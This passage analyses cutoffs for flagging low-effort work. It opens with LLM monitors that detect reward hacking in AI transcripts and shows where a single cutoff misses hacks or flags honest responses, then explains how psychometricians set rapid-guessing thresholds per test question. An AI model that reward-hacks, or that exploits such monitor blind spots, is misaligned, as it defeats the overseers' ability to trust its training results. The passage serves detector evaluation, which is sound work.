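GPT-5 Nano is the worst of the five at ranking responses, and its false-flag rate is much worse than that alone would suggest. It gives many honest responses high scores, so a cutoff of 0.5 means something different for it than for Gemini.

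The cutoff also worked differently across datasets. Two of them, METR's MALT and the Patronus benchmark, consist of long transcripts in which agents use tools over many turns. The four stronger detectors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four datasets, mostly because the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on the long transcripts, at 83.0% compared with 73.6% on the other datasets.

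The published rates are enough to work out how the false flags were divided:

| Detector | False flags, two tool-use datasets | False flags, other four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | about 7% | about 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | about 10% | about 2% |

On the tool-use transcripts, GPT-5 Nano flagged fewer honest responses and caught fewer hacks, by about 15 points. This suggests its scores were simply lower there, which a separate cutoff could correct. Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged more honest responses and caught fewer hacks. Its AUROC dropped from 0.978 to 0.878, so it was worse at telling hacks from honest responses, and moving the cutoff would recover only part of the loss.

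Quan and colleagues caution that the tool-use datasets differ from the others in length, format, type of hack and labeling. The gap shows that one cutoff can fail when the data source changes, but it doesn't show that difficulty is the cause.

A pooled AUROC can hide this kind of problem. For example, an invented detector might score every response in dataset A near 0.8 and every response in dataset B near 0.2, but be unable to tell hacked from honest responses within either dataset. Dataset A has 90 hacked responses and 10 honest ones, and dataset B has 10 hacked and 90 honest. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a hacked response with an honest one.

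- In 8,100 pairs, the hacked response is from A and the honest one is from B, so the hacked one scores higher.
- In 1,800 pairs, both are from the same dataset, and the hacked one scores higher half the time.
- In 100 pairs, the hacked response is from B and the honest one is from A, so the hacked one scores lower.

The pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90, although the AUROC within each dataset is 0.5, because the detector's score only distinguishes one dataset from another. The datasets in *RH-Detect* are close to half hacked and half honest, so the two AUROC columns in the table differ by at most 0.04. The split could be much more uneven in a real training run, for example if only its olympiad problems had leaked answers.

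### One cutoff for two prompts

A high AUROC within each dataset doesn't show that a particular cutoff works well, because AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the cutoff. This invented example uses a score like TRACE's, where higher means less effort. Honest responses average 0.60 on an easy prompt and 0.25 on a hard one, while hacked responses average 0.85 on both. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the two prompts have equal numbers of responses.

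The average honest score is (0.60 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.425, and TRACE's rule of using the initial policy's average would put the cutoff there. On the easy prompt, this cutoff is 1.75 standard deviations below the honest average, and about 96% of a normal distribution lies above it. On the hard prompt, it is 1.75 standard deviations above the honest average, and about 4% lies above it. A more cautious operator might raise the cutoff to about 0.724.

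| | Cutoff 0.425 | Cutoff 0.724 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest responses flagged, easy prompt | 96.0% | 10.7% |
| Honest responses flagged, hard prompt | 4.0% | almost none |
| Average false-flag rate | 50% | 5.3% |
| Hacked responses missed, either prompt | almost none | 10.4% |

The higher cutoff looks reasonable on average, but all the false flags come from the easy prompt, and the detector now misses a tenth of the hacks on the hard prompt for no benefit. Honest responses to the hard prompt score so low that a lower cutoff, used only for that prompt, would catch nearly all the hacks and still flag almost no honest responses. The pooled AUROC in this example is 0.98 whichever cutoff the operator picks.

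Part of the trouble at 0.425 comes from using an average. When honest scores are distributed symmetrically, a cutoff at their average flags half of the honest responses, even if every prompt is equally difficult. With equal numbers of hacked and honest responses, flagging every hack and half of the honest responses gives an F1 of 0.80. Wang and colleagues got an F1 close to 1.0 in one of their mathematics experiments, so most honest scores there were presumably below the initial policy's average. Their rule worked on that data but isn't guaranteed to work on other data.

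The average also changes with the mix of prompts. If four-fifths of the responses are to the hard prompt, the average falls to 0.32, and this cutoff flags 24% of the honest responses to the hard prompt. If four-fifths are to the easy prompt, the average is 0.53, and the cutoff flags 0.3% of the honest responses to the hard prompt, even though the model and that prompt are the same.

Prompts don't need separate cutoffs if difficulty shifts the honest scores only a little compared with their distance from the hacked scores. Suppose honest responses to the easy prompt averaged 0.35 instead of 0.60. A single cutoff of 0.60 would then flag about 0.6% of them and almost no honest responses to the hard prompt, and it would miss about 0.6% of the hacks.

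### Plotting false flags by difficulty

Plotting the false-flag rate on clean prompts against difficulty shows which situation applies. Any flag on a clean prompt should be false.

1. Collect clean prompts that resemble the ones in training.
2. Have the initial policy answer each prompt many times, say 20, and record how often it fails. This failure rate is the measure of difficulty.
3. Sort the prompts into bands, such as failure rates of 0–20%, 20–40% and so on.
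4. Have the model under test answer the same prompts again. Keep only the responses that earn the reward, and calculate their effort scores.
5. Apply the single cutoff and plot the share of responses flagged in each band.

If the line is roughly flat and low, a single cutoff is not causing uneven false flags. If it slopes, the cutoff is too strict for some prompts and may be too lenient for others. In the invented example, the line would drop from 96% to 4% at the first cutoff and from 10.7% to almost zero at the second. Even in a band with no false flags, the cutoff may be so far above the honest scores that hacked responses also fall below it, and clean prompts can't be used to measure how many hacks a detector misses.

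The failure rate should come from the model because how hard people find a prompt can be a poor substitute. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave models and Italian speakers the same choices about the meanings of invented words. The number of reasoning tokens that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used had no consistent relation to how hard people found each choice.

Failure rate is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A recall question can have a high failure rate but need little work, since a model that is unsure of a date may fail 70% of the time yet give the right answer immediately whenever it succeeds. Drawing separate lines for recall, calculation and tool use is therefore sensible. On questions with four options, a model that guesses blindly fails only 75% of the time, so the hardest questions end up in a lower band of failure rates.

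The hardest bands will also contain few rewarded responses, so their flag rates will be uncertain. If 5 of 100 responses are flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and the range is wider if the responses come from only a few prompts.

The final step is to look at the individual prompts within each band, because a false-flag rate of 10% could mean that the detector flags a tenth of the honest responses to every prompt, or that it flags every honest response to one prompt in ten. The plot looks the same in both cases, but in the second case the bands are too coarse, and only a per-prompt cutoff could fix the problem.

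## How test designers set a cutoff for each question

Test designers can fit a cutoff to each question because hundreds or thousands of people answer it. Their methods all rely on the assumption, stated in Holopainen and colleagues' simulation study, that people who try harder also take longer. If so, a question's response times include both rapid guesses and engaged responses (the testing field's name for answers from people who are trying), and a sensible cutoff lies between the two groups. Any response that takes no longer than the cutoff counts as a rapid guess.

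Rios and Deng sort the methods into those that need no data, those that need response times, and those that need both response times and whether each answer was right.

The invented question below has four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. It has 200 responses with a mean time of 40 seconds. Forty are rapid guesses, but a test designer who sees only the table would not know that.

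| Time in seconds | Responses | Correct | Correct up to this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 20 | 5 | 5 of 20 (25.0%) |
| 3–4 | 7 | 2 | 7 of 27 (25.9%) |
| 4–5 | 5 | 1 | 8 of 32 (25.0%) |
| 5–6 | 3 | 0 | 8 of 35 (22.9%) |
| 6–8 | 4 | 2 | 10 of 39 (25.6%) |
| 8–10 | 2 | 1 | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| 10–15 | 7 | 2 | 13 of 48 (27.1%) |
| 15–20 | 12 | 4 | 17 of 60 (28.3%) |
| 20–30 | 31 | 19 | 36 of 91 (39.6%) |
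| 30–45 | 42 | 29 | 65 of 133 (48.9%) |
| 45–60 | 27 | 20 | 85 of 160 (53.1%) |
| 60–90 | 26 | 19 | 104 of 186 (55.9%) |
| Over 90 | 14 | 9 | 113 of 200 (56.5%) |

### A constant, or a rule based on the question's appearance

Test designers can apply a constant cutoff, such as three seconds, to any question without collecting data, but doing so assumes that the fastest honest response takes about the same time on every question.

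The procedure includes no rule for choosing the number. *Treating Rapid Responses as Incorrect for Non-Timed Formative Tests* (2019) examined a five-second rule on about 75,000 classroom tests from two California high schools. In 2020, Sahin and Colvin tried seven constants, from 5 to 60 seconds. On the invented question, a three-second cutoff flags 20 responses.

A designer can do a little better by basing each cutoff on how long the question takes to read. Longer questions take more time, as do questions with a table or a figure. A designer might set the cutoff at 3 seconds for a one-line question, 5 for a short paragraph and 10 for a long passage. If the invented question is a short paragraph, its cutoff is 5 seconds, which flags 32 responses.

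Setting cutoffs by question length also needs no response data, so a designer can do it before anyone takes the test. But the designer still has to judge how many seconds to assign to each length. Length is also only part of what makes a question slow, since a one-line algebra question can take longer than a page of easy reading.

Surface-feature cutoffs are usually credited to a 2005 study by Wise and Kong. However, *Comparing different response time threshold setting methods to detect low effort* (Soland, Kuhfeld and Rios, 2021) describes that study as inspecting histograms, which is a different method.

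### Looking for two humps

Schnipke, who studied response times in the 1990s, distinguished "solution behavior" from "rapid-guessing behavior". If test takers show both on a question, a histogram of its response times should have two humps, a narrow one within the first few seconds and a wider one later.

1. Plot the response times for one question.
2. Check that there are two humps, and that the early one is fast enough to be guessing.
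3. Put the cutoff in the dip between them.

On the invented question, about 7 responses arrive per second in the first few seconds. The rate falls to 1 per second between 8 and 10 seconds, then rises to about 3 per second between 20 and 30 seconds. A person looking at this plot would probably choose a cutoff of about 9 seconds.

The method needs enough responses to make the humps visible. The dip in the invented question has two responses across two seconds, so a few more or fewer responses would move the dip. Another person might reasonably choose a cutoff of 8 or 10 seconds.

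If the histogram has only one hump, there is no dip at which to set a cutoff. Test designers can't tell from the plot whether nobody guessed or whether the guessers took about as long as the fastest engaged people, so that the humps merged.

According to Soland and colleagues, nearly all of the histograms that Wise and Kong inspected had two humps, with the early one peaking below 10 seconds. Even when the humps are clear, somebody has to look at every plot. This is manageable for a test of 40 questions but not for a computer-adaptive test, which may draw on thousands of questions and chooses each one based on the person's performance so far.

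### A percentage of the mean time

Wise and Ma developed the normative threshold method in 2012 for tests of that size. The procedure is short.

1. Calculate the mean response time for the question.
2. Take 10% of it.
3. If the result is more than 10 seconds, use 10 seconds.

The invented question has a mean of 40 seconds, so its cutoff is 4 seconds, which flags 27 responses. A question with a mean of 150 seconds would get the 10-second cap.

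The method uses the mean as a rough guide to how much time the question requires. It can set a cutoff for any question that has a mean, without needing correct answers, two humps or a large sample. This is a large part of why NWEA uses it on its MAP Growth tests.

Wise and Ma chose 10% because the responses it flagged were correct about as often as random guesses, and because it mostly agreed with visual inspection. No theory underlies the figure. Soland and colleagues object that using it applies results from a single study, although a large one, to every other test. Some researchers use 20% or 30% instead, which on the invented question gives 8 seconds or, before the cap, 12. Wise and Kuhfeld warned in 2020 that such long cutoffs may flag people who read the question but gave it less time than it needed, which is a kind of low effort but not rapid guessing.

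Using the mean causes two problems of its own. One person who leaves the invented question open for half an hour raises the mean by almost 9 seconds and the cutoff from 4 seconds to 4.9. Guessers pull the mean down, so the cutoff misses more guesses when more people guess. If half of the 200 people had guessed, the mean would have been about 26 seconds and the cutoff 2.6.

### Where accuracy leaves chance level

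The methods so far ignore whether the answers were right. Guo and colleagues' cumulative-proportion method, from 2016, uses this information directly. For each time t, calculate

CUMP(t) = the share of correct answers among everyone who took t seconds or less.

Sideridis and Alghamdi (2024), in *Identifying quality responses using an analysis of response times*, describe the typical curve. It starts near chance level, because the very fastest people are guessing, and ends at the share of all test takers who got the question right. The cutoff C is the last time at which the curve is still at or below the chance level g:

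C = max{ t : CUMP(t) ≤ g }.

The last column of the table shows this curve. With g at 25%, the curve is exactly at chance at 3 seconds, slightly above it at 4, exactly at chance again at 5, and below it at 6. From 8 seconds on, it stays above chance. The cutoff is therefore 6 seconds, which flags 35 responses. Using the first crossing instead of the last would have given a cutoff of 3 seconds.

The procedure needs right-or-wrong scoring, a known chance level and enough fast responses to make the early part of the curve meaningful. One lucky answer among the first three people puts the curve at 33%. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, deal with this by ignoring the curve at the ten fastest responses. Calculating accuracy over all responses so far, instead of separately for each second, also smooths the curve but makes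 it slow to reflect changes in accuracy. Two of the four people who took 6 to 8 seconds were right, yet the curve rose by less than 3 percentage points.

Some questions are so hard, or have such a tempting wrong option, that engaged people do worse than chance. The curve for these questions starts at chance and falls, so Holopainen and colleagues reverse the rule and set the cutoff at the last time the curve is at or above chance. If the overall share correct exactly equals chance, the cutoff is undefined.

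The method also gives no cutoff if the curve never reaches chance level, which happened for nearly a quarter of the 7,826 reading questions that Soland and colleagues analyzed. Their test was adaptive, and people get about half of the questions right on such a test, so the curve is less likely to dip to 25%. The cutoff can come too late when engaged people are right about as often as guessers, because the curve then stays close to chance and may cross it for the last time very late. In the simulations by Holopainen and colleagues, 72% of the unusably late cutoffs came from two-option questions that engaged people also got right about half the time.

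The most doubtful assumption is that guessers are right exactly as often as chance, because people who guess don't pick options at random. Holopainen and colleagues cite a study of 15 four-option questions in which rapid guessers preferred the middle options and were right 33% of the time when the answer was B, but 14% of the time when it was D.

The cutoff can change even if the people and their response times stay the same, because it also depends on how many of the fastest answers were right. In the invented question, 8 of the 35 fastest answers were right, and the cutoff was 6 seconds. If the correct option were D and only 5 were right, the curve would still be at 23% at 20 seconds, and the cutoff would move to 20 seconds. If the correct option were B and about a third were right throughout, the curve would never come down to 25%, and there would be no cutoff.

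### Fitting two overlapping distributions

Rios and Guo's method from 2020 automates the search for two humps. It treats the logarithm of response time, y = ln t, as a mixture of two normal distributions. Their method is known as the mixture lognormal, because a quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm has a normal one. The density is

f(y) = π₁ f₁(y) + π₂ f₂(y),

where f₁ is a normal density with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for the faster group, f₂ is the same for the slower group, and π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of the responses, which add up to 1. Converting back to seconds gives

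p(t) = [π₁ f₁(ln t) + π₂ f₂(ln t)] / t.

In outline, the version that Holopainen and colleagues used in their mutual-information paper runs as follows.

1. Fit one normal distribution to the log times, then fit a mixture of two. Compare them with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.
2. If one distribution does as well, stop. There is no sign of a separate group of guessers.
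3. Check that the faster group contains less than half of the responses and peaks earlier than the slower group.
4. Find the two peaks of p(t), which lie near exp(μ₁ − σ₁²) and exp(μ₂ − σ₂²).
5. Put the cutoff at the lowest point of p(t) between them.

Suppose the fit to the invented question puts 20% of responses in a fast group with a median of 3 seconds and 80% in a slow group with a median of 40 seconds, with σ = 0.6 for both. The peaks are then at about 2 and 28 seconds. Between them, p(t) is 0.0062 at 8 seconds, 0.0054 at 9.5 and 0.0067 at 12. The lowest point is at about 9.5 seconds, so that is the cutoff, and it flags about 40 responses.

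The calculation doesn't use correct answers or a known chance level, so the popularity of option B doesn't affect it. But the method needs enough responses to estimate five numbers (two means, two standard deviations and one share), and it needs the response times to follow two lognormal distributions.

The mixture method gives no cutoff when one distribution fits as well as two, when the fitting procedure doesn't settle on a solution, or when the groups overlap so much that the smaller hump disappears into the larger one. Whether it disappears can depend on the scale. Holopainen and colleagues looked for the dip between humps in simulated data that contained guessers. With the same data and the same fitted mixtures, one hump was hidden in 1.8% of cases on the seconds scale but in 47.7% on the log scale. Fitting the mixture on the log scale and then converting it back to seconds before looking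 for the dip avoids most of this problem.

Real response times may also contain more than two groups. Soland and colleagues looked at 7,597 reading questions for which a single group was not the best fit, and found that two groups fitted best for only 807 of them. Three groups often fitted best, and researchers have no agreed way of interpreting the middle one. It could be people who read the question and then gave up, or who are just quick.

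### Using information about the test taker or the answer

In 2019 Wise proposed a method that tests whether the answers reveal anything about the person's ability. It doesn't require the chance-level assumption or two humps. People with higher scores on the whole test are more likely to get a particular question right when they try, but their overall scores should make almost no difference when they guess, whichever option is popular among guessers.

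To apply this method, test designers sort the responses to one question into narrow bands of response time. Within each band, they calculate the correlation between answering the question correctly and the overall test score. The correlation should be close to zero in the fastest bands, and they set the cutoff where it starts to rise clearly. A second version of the method also requires accuracy to rise at that point.

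This method needs far more data than the others, because every band must have enough people to calculate a correlation. The invented question has four responses between 6 and 8 seconds and two between 8 and 10, so its correlations there would be meaningless. The method also gives no cutoff if the correlation never rises, for example on a badly written question that strong and weak students get right equally often. And someone has to decide how large a rise is enough, which is hard to specify for all questions at once.

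Holopainen and colleagues use "information" in a different sense. Their method looks for the cutoff that makes response time most useful for predicting whether the answer is right. Let X record whether a response is at or below a trial cutoff, and let Y record whether it is correct. The mutual information between X and Y, measured in bits, is

I(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

with the sum running over the four combinations of fast or slow and right or wrong. It is zero when knowing X tells you nothing about Y. It is 1 bit, the most it can be for two yes-or-no variables, when each occurs half the time and X determines Y completely.

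At a trial cutoff of 6 seconds on the invented question, 8 responses are fast and right, 27 are fast and wrong, 105 are slow and right, and 60 are slow and wrong. Take the fast, wrong responses. They make up 0.135 of the total. If speed and correctness had nothing to do with each other, the share would be 0.175 × 0.435 = 0.076, so this combination contributes 0.135 × log₂(0.135 / 0.076), or about 0.112. Adding the other three gives

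−0.052 + 0.112 + 0.090 − 0.078 = 0.072 bits.

Repeating this for other cutoffs gives the following.

| Trial cutoff in seconds | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in bits | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.035 |

There is a small peak at 6 seconds and a higher one at 20. The method uses the highest peak, so the cutoff is 20 seconds, which flags 60 responses. This cutoff is poor because, in the invented data, people who tried but answered within 20 seconds were often wrong. It therefore separates hasty work from careful work better than it separates guessing from trying. Holopainen and colleagues warn about this problem.

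They offer several ways around it. One is to search only up to the first time at which the difference in accuracy between fast and slow responses changes sign. This changes nothing on the invented question, because the fast responses are less accurate than the slow ones at every trial cutoff. Another is to search for two cutoffs at once, which divides the responses into three groups, and to use the smaller one to flag rapid guessing. On the invented question the best pair is 6 and 20 seconds, so the cutoff for guessing is 6 seconds.

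Another version uses the option each person chose instead of whether the answer was right. If guessers favor the middle options, the mix of choices changes at the point where guessing gives way to reading, even if accuracy hardly changes. This version also works on questionnaires, which have no right answers.

All three versions need only the responses and their times, and they assume nothing about how either is distributed. They always return a cutoff unless every response is the same, which can happen with fewer than about 100 people. This means they return a meaningless cutoff when nobody has guessed, and someone has to notice it. The other methods partly avoid this problem.

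The versions can give very different cutoffs on real data. Holopainen and colleagues applied these versions, along with the cumulative-proportion and mixture methods, to Finnish students' answers to 98 multiple-choice mathematics questions from PISA 2022, an international school survey. They chose three questions to show the methods' strengths and weaknesses, so these are not typical. The cutoffs are in seconds.

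| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 39 | 58 | 40 |
| Cumulative proportion | none | 66 | 159 |
| Lognormal mixture | 6 | 17 | none |
| Mutual information, right or wrong | 5 | 52 | 102 |
| Mutual information, option chosen | 45 | 14 | 102 |
| Mutual information, smaller of two cutoffs | 132 | 51 | 7 |

A cutoff above the median would classify more than half of the students as guessers, so most of the entries for question C are useless for identifying guessers. On each question, only one version of the mutual-information method gave a plausible cutoff, and it was a different version each time. Guessers avoided the first and last options on question B, which is probably why the version that uses the chosen option worked there.

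### The cutoffs compared on one question

The errors are directly visible in the invented question because its 40 guesses are known. Five of those guesses took longer than 6 seconds, and the fastest engaged response took between 6 and 8 seconds.

| Method | Cutoff in seconds | Guesses missed, of 40 | Engaged responses flagged, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% of the mean | 4 | 13 | 0 |
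| Surface features | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Cumulative proportion | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Mutual information, smaller of two cutoffs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Inspection of the histogram | about 9 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Lognormal mixture | about 9.5 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Mutual information, one cutoff | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The longest cutoff is more than six times the shortest, for the same question and the same people. The mixture method does well here partly because the invented times follow two lognormal distributions, which times on a real test may not do.

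When one method gives no cutoff, a designer can try another. Rios and Guo used the cumulative-proportion method first and the mixture method when that failed. Other researchers have since recommended the reverse order. Leaving a question without a cutoff is risky even if nobody seems to have guessed on it. Soland and colleagues point out that the next group of test takers might guess, and they suggest returning to such questions after collecting more responses.

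### Probabilities instead of a cutoff

Any cutoff gives different labels to responses just below and just above it. Under the fitted mixture, a 9-second response to the invented question is almost equally likely to be a guess or a real attempt, so labeling it as either one ignores that uncertainty.

A latent-class model retains the uncertainty about whether a response is engaged or disengaged. The class is called "latent" because nobody observes it, so the model has to infer it. Wang and Xu published such a model in 2015, and Ulitzsch and colleagues published another in 2020. Holopainen and colleagues describe the 2020 model, which has three parts.

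**Engagement.** The probability that person i engages with question j is

P(engaged) = exp(φᵢ − ιⱼ) / [1 + exp(φᵢ − ιⱼ)],

where φᵢ is the person's tendency to engage and ιⱼ is how strongly the question puts people off. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%.

**Correctness.** An engaged person gets the question right with probability exp(θᵢ − bⱼ) / [1 + exp(θᵢ − bⱼ)], where θᵢ is the person's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. A disengaged person gets it right at chance level, whatever their ability.

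An engaged person's log response time is normally distributed around βⱼ − τᵢ, where βⱼ is how much time question j requires and τᵢ is how fast person i generally works. Disengaged people's log response times all follow one distribution, regardless of the person or question.

Wang and Xu's model uses one probability of engagement for everyone and a more elaborate formula for correctness. Ulitzsch and colleagues let engagement, ability and speed be correlated across people, so their model can represent, for instance, weaker students disengaging more often.

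Once the model has estimated all these quantities from the whole test, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular response was engaged:

P(engaged | time, answer) = E / (E + D).

E is the prior probability of engagement, multiplied by the density of this response time for an engaged person and by the probability of this answer for an engaged person. D is the same product for a disengaged person.

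If 80% of people are engaged on the invented question and an engaged person is right 65% of the time, a 9-second response has a 49% probability of coming from an engaged person, based on response time alone. That probability rises to 72% if the answer was right and falls to 31% if it was wrong, because engaged people are right more often than guessers. A fixed cutoff at 9.5 seconds would flag the response whether the answer was right or wrong.

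In effect, the dividing line depends on the person as well as the question. If the rest of the test shows that this person usually takes about a quarter less time than others, and the other numbers stay the same, the 9-second response time alone gives a 75% probability of engagement instead of 49%.

The model requires more assumptions. It assumes that guessers are right at chance level, which the popularity of options B and C contradicts, and that guessing takes about the same time on every question. It also assumes that response time and the answer are independent, given a person's traits and whether they were engaged. Soland and colleagues add that such models are hard to use in operational testing because much standard software cannot estimate them, and harder still to use with adaptive tests because each person sees only a small part of the question pool. The model also estimates everything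 together from many people answering many questions, so it cannot produce a result for one question alone.

### From single responses to a test taker

A rapid guess on one question says little about a person. Wise and Kong therefore added up the flags across the test, and named the result response time effort:

RTE = number of responses slower than their question's cutoff / number of questions.

A person who is never flagged has an RTE of 1, and a person flagged on 6 of 40 questions has an RTE of 34/40, or 0.85. A higher RTE means more effort. The usual rule treats an RTE below 0.9 as a sign that the person's score may not reflect what they know. On a 40-question test, four flags give an RTE of exactly 0.9, so it takes five to fall below that threshold.

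Soland and colleagues report that RTE is very consistent within a test, with a reliability of around 0.97 out of 1. It also tends to agree with what people say about their own effort. Designers can do the same calculation for each question instead of each person. The result is the question's response time fidelity, the share of people who engaged with it. For the invented question, with a cutoff of 6 seconds, this is 165/200, or 0.825.

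Depending on the test, a researcher may drop a person with a low RTE from the data or use effort-moderated scoring. This less drastic option treats only the flagged responses as missing and calculates the score from the rest.

Any error in the cutoffs carries over into the RTE. For example, a person might answer 5 of 40 questions in about 5 seconds each and take plenty of time over the others. If all the questions resemble the invented one, cutoffs at 10% of the mean flag none of these responses, and the RTE is 1. Cumulative-proportion cutoffs flag all five, so the RTE is 0.875 and the person fails the 0.9 rule.

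Adding up flags protects people from occasional false ones. If the cutoffs wrongly flag 2% of engaged responses, and the errors are independent, a person who tries on all 40 questions has about a 0.1% chance of falling below 0.9. If the cutoffs wrongly flag 5%, that chance rises to about 5%. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a naturally fast reader will come close to the cutoff on many questions.

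## How well item-specific cutoffs work on tests

Different methods gave cutoffs from 3 to 20 seconds for the invented question, and they disagree widely on real tests too. How much this matters depends on how the test designer uses the flags. The choice of method barely changes a large group's average score, but it can decide whether a particular student counts as a guesser.

### Constant and fitted cutoffs on the same tests

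In 2007, Kong, Wise and Bhola compared four methods: one constant for every question, cutoffs based on surface features, cutoffs chosen by inspecting histograms, and cutoffs from a mixture of two distributions. They judged the results with checks that Wise and Kong had developed for response time effort (RTE). By those checks, RTE should be consistent within a test, agree with what people say about their own effort, and be mostly unrelated to their ability. Flagged answers should also be right about as often as random guesses. The four methods gave very similar results, so by these checks the constant did as well as the fitted cutoffs.

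However, these checks are easy to pass. RTE adds up flags over a whole test, so it can look sound even when many individual flags are wrong. Rios and Deng also object to two common forms of evidence. Chance-level accuracy is weak evidence for a method that uses accuracy to set its cutoff, because the method produces that result by design. A high correlation between RTE and test scores partly reflects how many people guessed, whichever method the researcher used.

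For their meta-analysis, Rios and Deng therefore left out both checks and looked at how much the choice of method changed the results. They reviewed 958 studies and kept 19 that had applied at least two methods to the same low-stakes test. For percentages, they measured the difference with Cohen's h:

h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. An h of 0.26 is the difference between flagging 5% of responses and flagging 12%. An h of 0.02 is the difference between a question that 60% of people get right and one that 61% get right.

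| Outcome | Average difference between methods | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses flagged | h = 0.26 | 54 |
| Share of people with an RTE below 0.9 | h = 0.35 | 85 |
| Question difficulty, after removing guesses or guessers | h = 0.02 | 53 |
| Average test score, after removing guesses or guessers | 0.05 standard deviations | 16 |

The methods classified different people as guessers, but this hardly affected the averages. Constant cutoffs and those based on surface features tended to be the most lenient. In six of the seven studies that compared them with response-time cutoffs, they classified fewer people as guessers.

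Both results can be true because two methods can differ by less than a point in a group's average but by six points in one student's score. Suppose people get 60% of questions right when they try and 25% when they guess, and 5% of all responses are guesses. The group's average is 58.3% with the guesses left in, 59.1% if the cutoffs remove half of them, and 60% if they remove them all. A student who guesses on 10 of 40 questions has an expected score of 51% with the guesses left in, 54% if the cutoffs remove four of them, and 60% if they remove all ten.

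The evidence on scores is limited. All 16 comparisons came from two studies, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran from −0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations. Only one of the 16 compared a constant or surface-feature cutoff with a response-time cutoff. The others compared methods of the same kind, such as two constants. The result for question difficulty is better supported, since 21 of its comparisons were between the two different kinds of cutoff, with an average h of 0.01.

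Rios and Deng advise against constant cutoffs and cutoffs based on surface features when a score will affect an individual, such as in a decision to send a student to remedial classes. They worry that these cutoffs will miss guesses, and simulations suggest that missed guesses bias ability estimates more than false flags do.

Retests give more direct evidence about individual scores. Soland and colleagues describe work by Wise and Kuhfeld on people who retook a test soon after showing low effort on it. Rescoring the original test with cutoffs at 10% of each question's mean time removed roughly a third of the distortion in scores, while cutoffs at 20% or 30% removed more than two-thirds. All of these cutoffs were item-specific, so the improvement came from making them longer. Item-specific cutoffs that are too short can still leave most of the distortion in place.

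### Four fitted cutoffs on 7,826 reading questions

Soland and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with reading tests from 728,923 students in grades 3 to 8. The largest sample in the meta-analysis is exactly the same size, so the two are probably not independent. They compared four item-specific methods but did not include a constant cutoff. They dropped the usual 10-second cap on percentage-of-mean cutoffs and allowed cutoffs of up to 100 seconds for every method.

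| Method | Questions with a cutoff | Cutoffs above 100 seconds | Accuracy of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the mean | 7,826 | none | near chance, with some spread |
| 30% of the mean | 7,826 | 0.3% | about 45% |
| Cumulative proportion | 5,987 | 3% | very close to chance |
| Lognormal mixture | 7,597 | 13.3% | about 45% |

Blind guesses had a 25% chance of being right on nearly all the questions, so the flagged responses' 45% accuracy means many of the flagged students knew something. People who try on an adaptive test get about half the questions right. If fast engaged responses are also right half the time, only about a fifth of the flagged responses were blind guesses, because 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 45%.

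The cumulative-proportion method was bound to do well on accuracy, since it uses accuracy to set the cutoff. The result for 10% of the mean is more impressive because that method doesn't use the answers. But chance-level accuracy shows only that the flagged responses were mostly guesses, not how many guesses the cutoff missed, and the retest suggests that it missed many.

Cutoffs from the mixture method and from 30% of the mean averaged between 20 and 30 seconds, while those from the cumulative-proportion method and from 10% of the mean were mostly under 10 seconds. The first two methods flagged far more responses, so switching between the two pairs in effect changes the definition of low effort.

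Fitting a cutoff for each question also takes a lot of data. The full data set had over 115 million responses to 11,968 questions, but 4,142 of those questions had fewer than 100 responses each, and most of these had fewer than 20, so Soland and colleagues left them out. They note that even 100 responses may be too few for a stable cutoff, and that mixture models can need more than 1,000.

### Errors measured against reaction time

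None of these comparisons counts errors, because nobody knows which responses were guesses. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* used choice reaction time in place of that knowledge. Choice reaction time is how quickly a person can pick the correct response to a simple signal, and a person who is trying can hardly read and answer a question faster than that.

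The nine methods misclassified 8.0% to 9.6% of responses from Finnish speakers and 8.7% to 16.4% of responses from other students. All nine produced more missed guesses than false flags. The methods differed much more in whether they could set a cutoff than in their error rates when they could.

A cutoff's error rate is informative only alongside the share of responses that are guesses, because flagging nothing misclassifies every guess. Misclassifying 8% of responses is a great improvement on flagging nothing if 30% are guesses, but no improvement if 8% are.

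Reaction time is also an incomplete standard. In a later paper, Holopainen and colleagues point out that it probably identifies only completely thoughtless guesses and misses people who glance at a word before guessing. The researchers also had to estimate each student's reaction time from a separate task, and every question had just two options.

### Errors in simulated data

In a simulation, researchers know which responses are guesses because they generate them. Holopainen and colleagues simulated 4,680 conditions, 100 times each. In 4,320 conditions, either 5% or 10% of responses were rapid guesses, and the other 360 had no guessing. The conditions also varied in the number of people (500 or 2,500), the number of answer options (two or four), question difficulty, and whether guessers did slightly better or worse than chance.

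The response times were based on the vocabulary test, so they are all short. A typical engaged response took 1.8 seconds. A typical guess took 0.09 seconds in half of the conditions with guessing, which gave little overlap with engaged response times, and 0.67 seconds in the other half, which gave heavy overlap.

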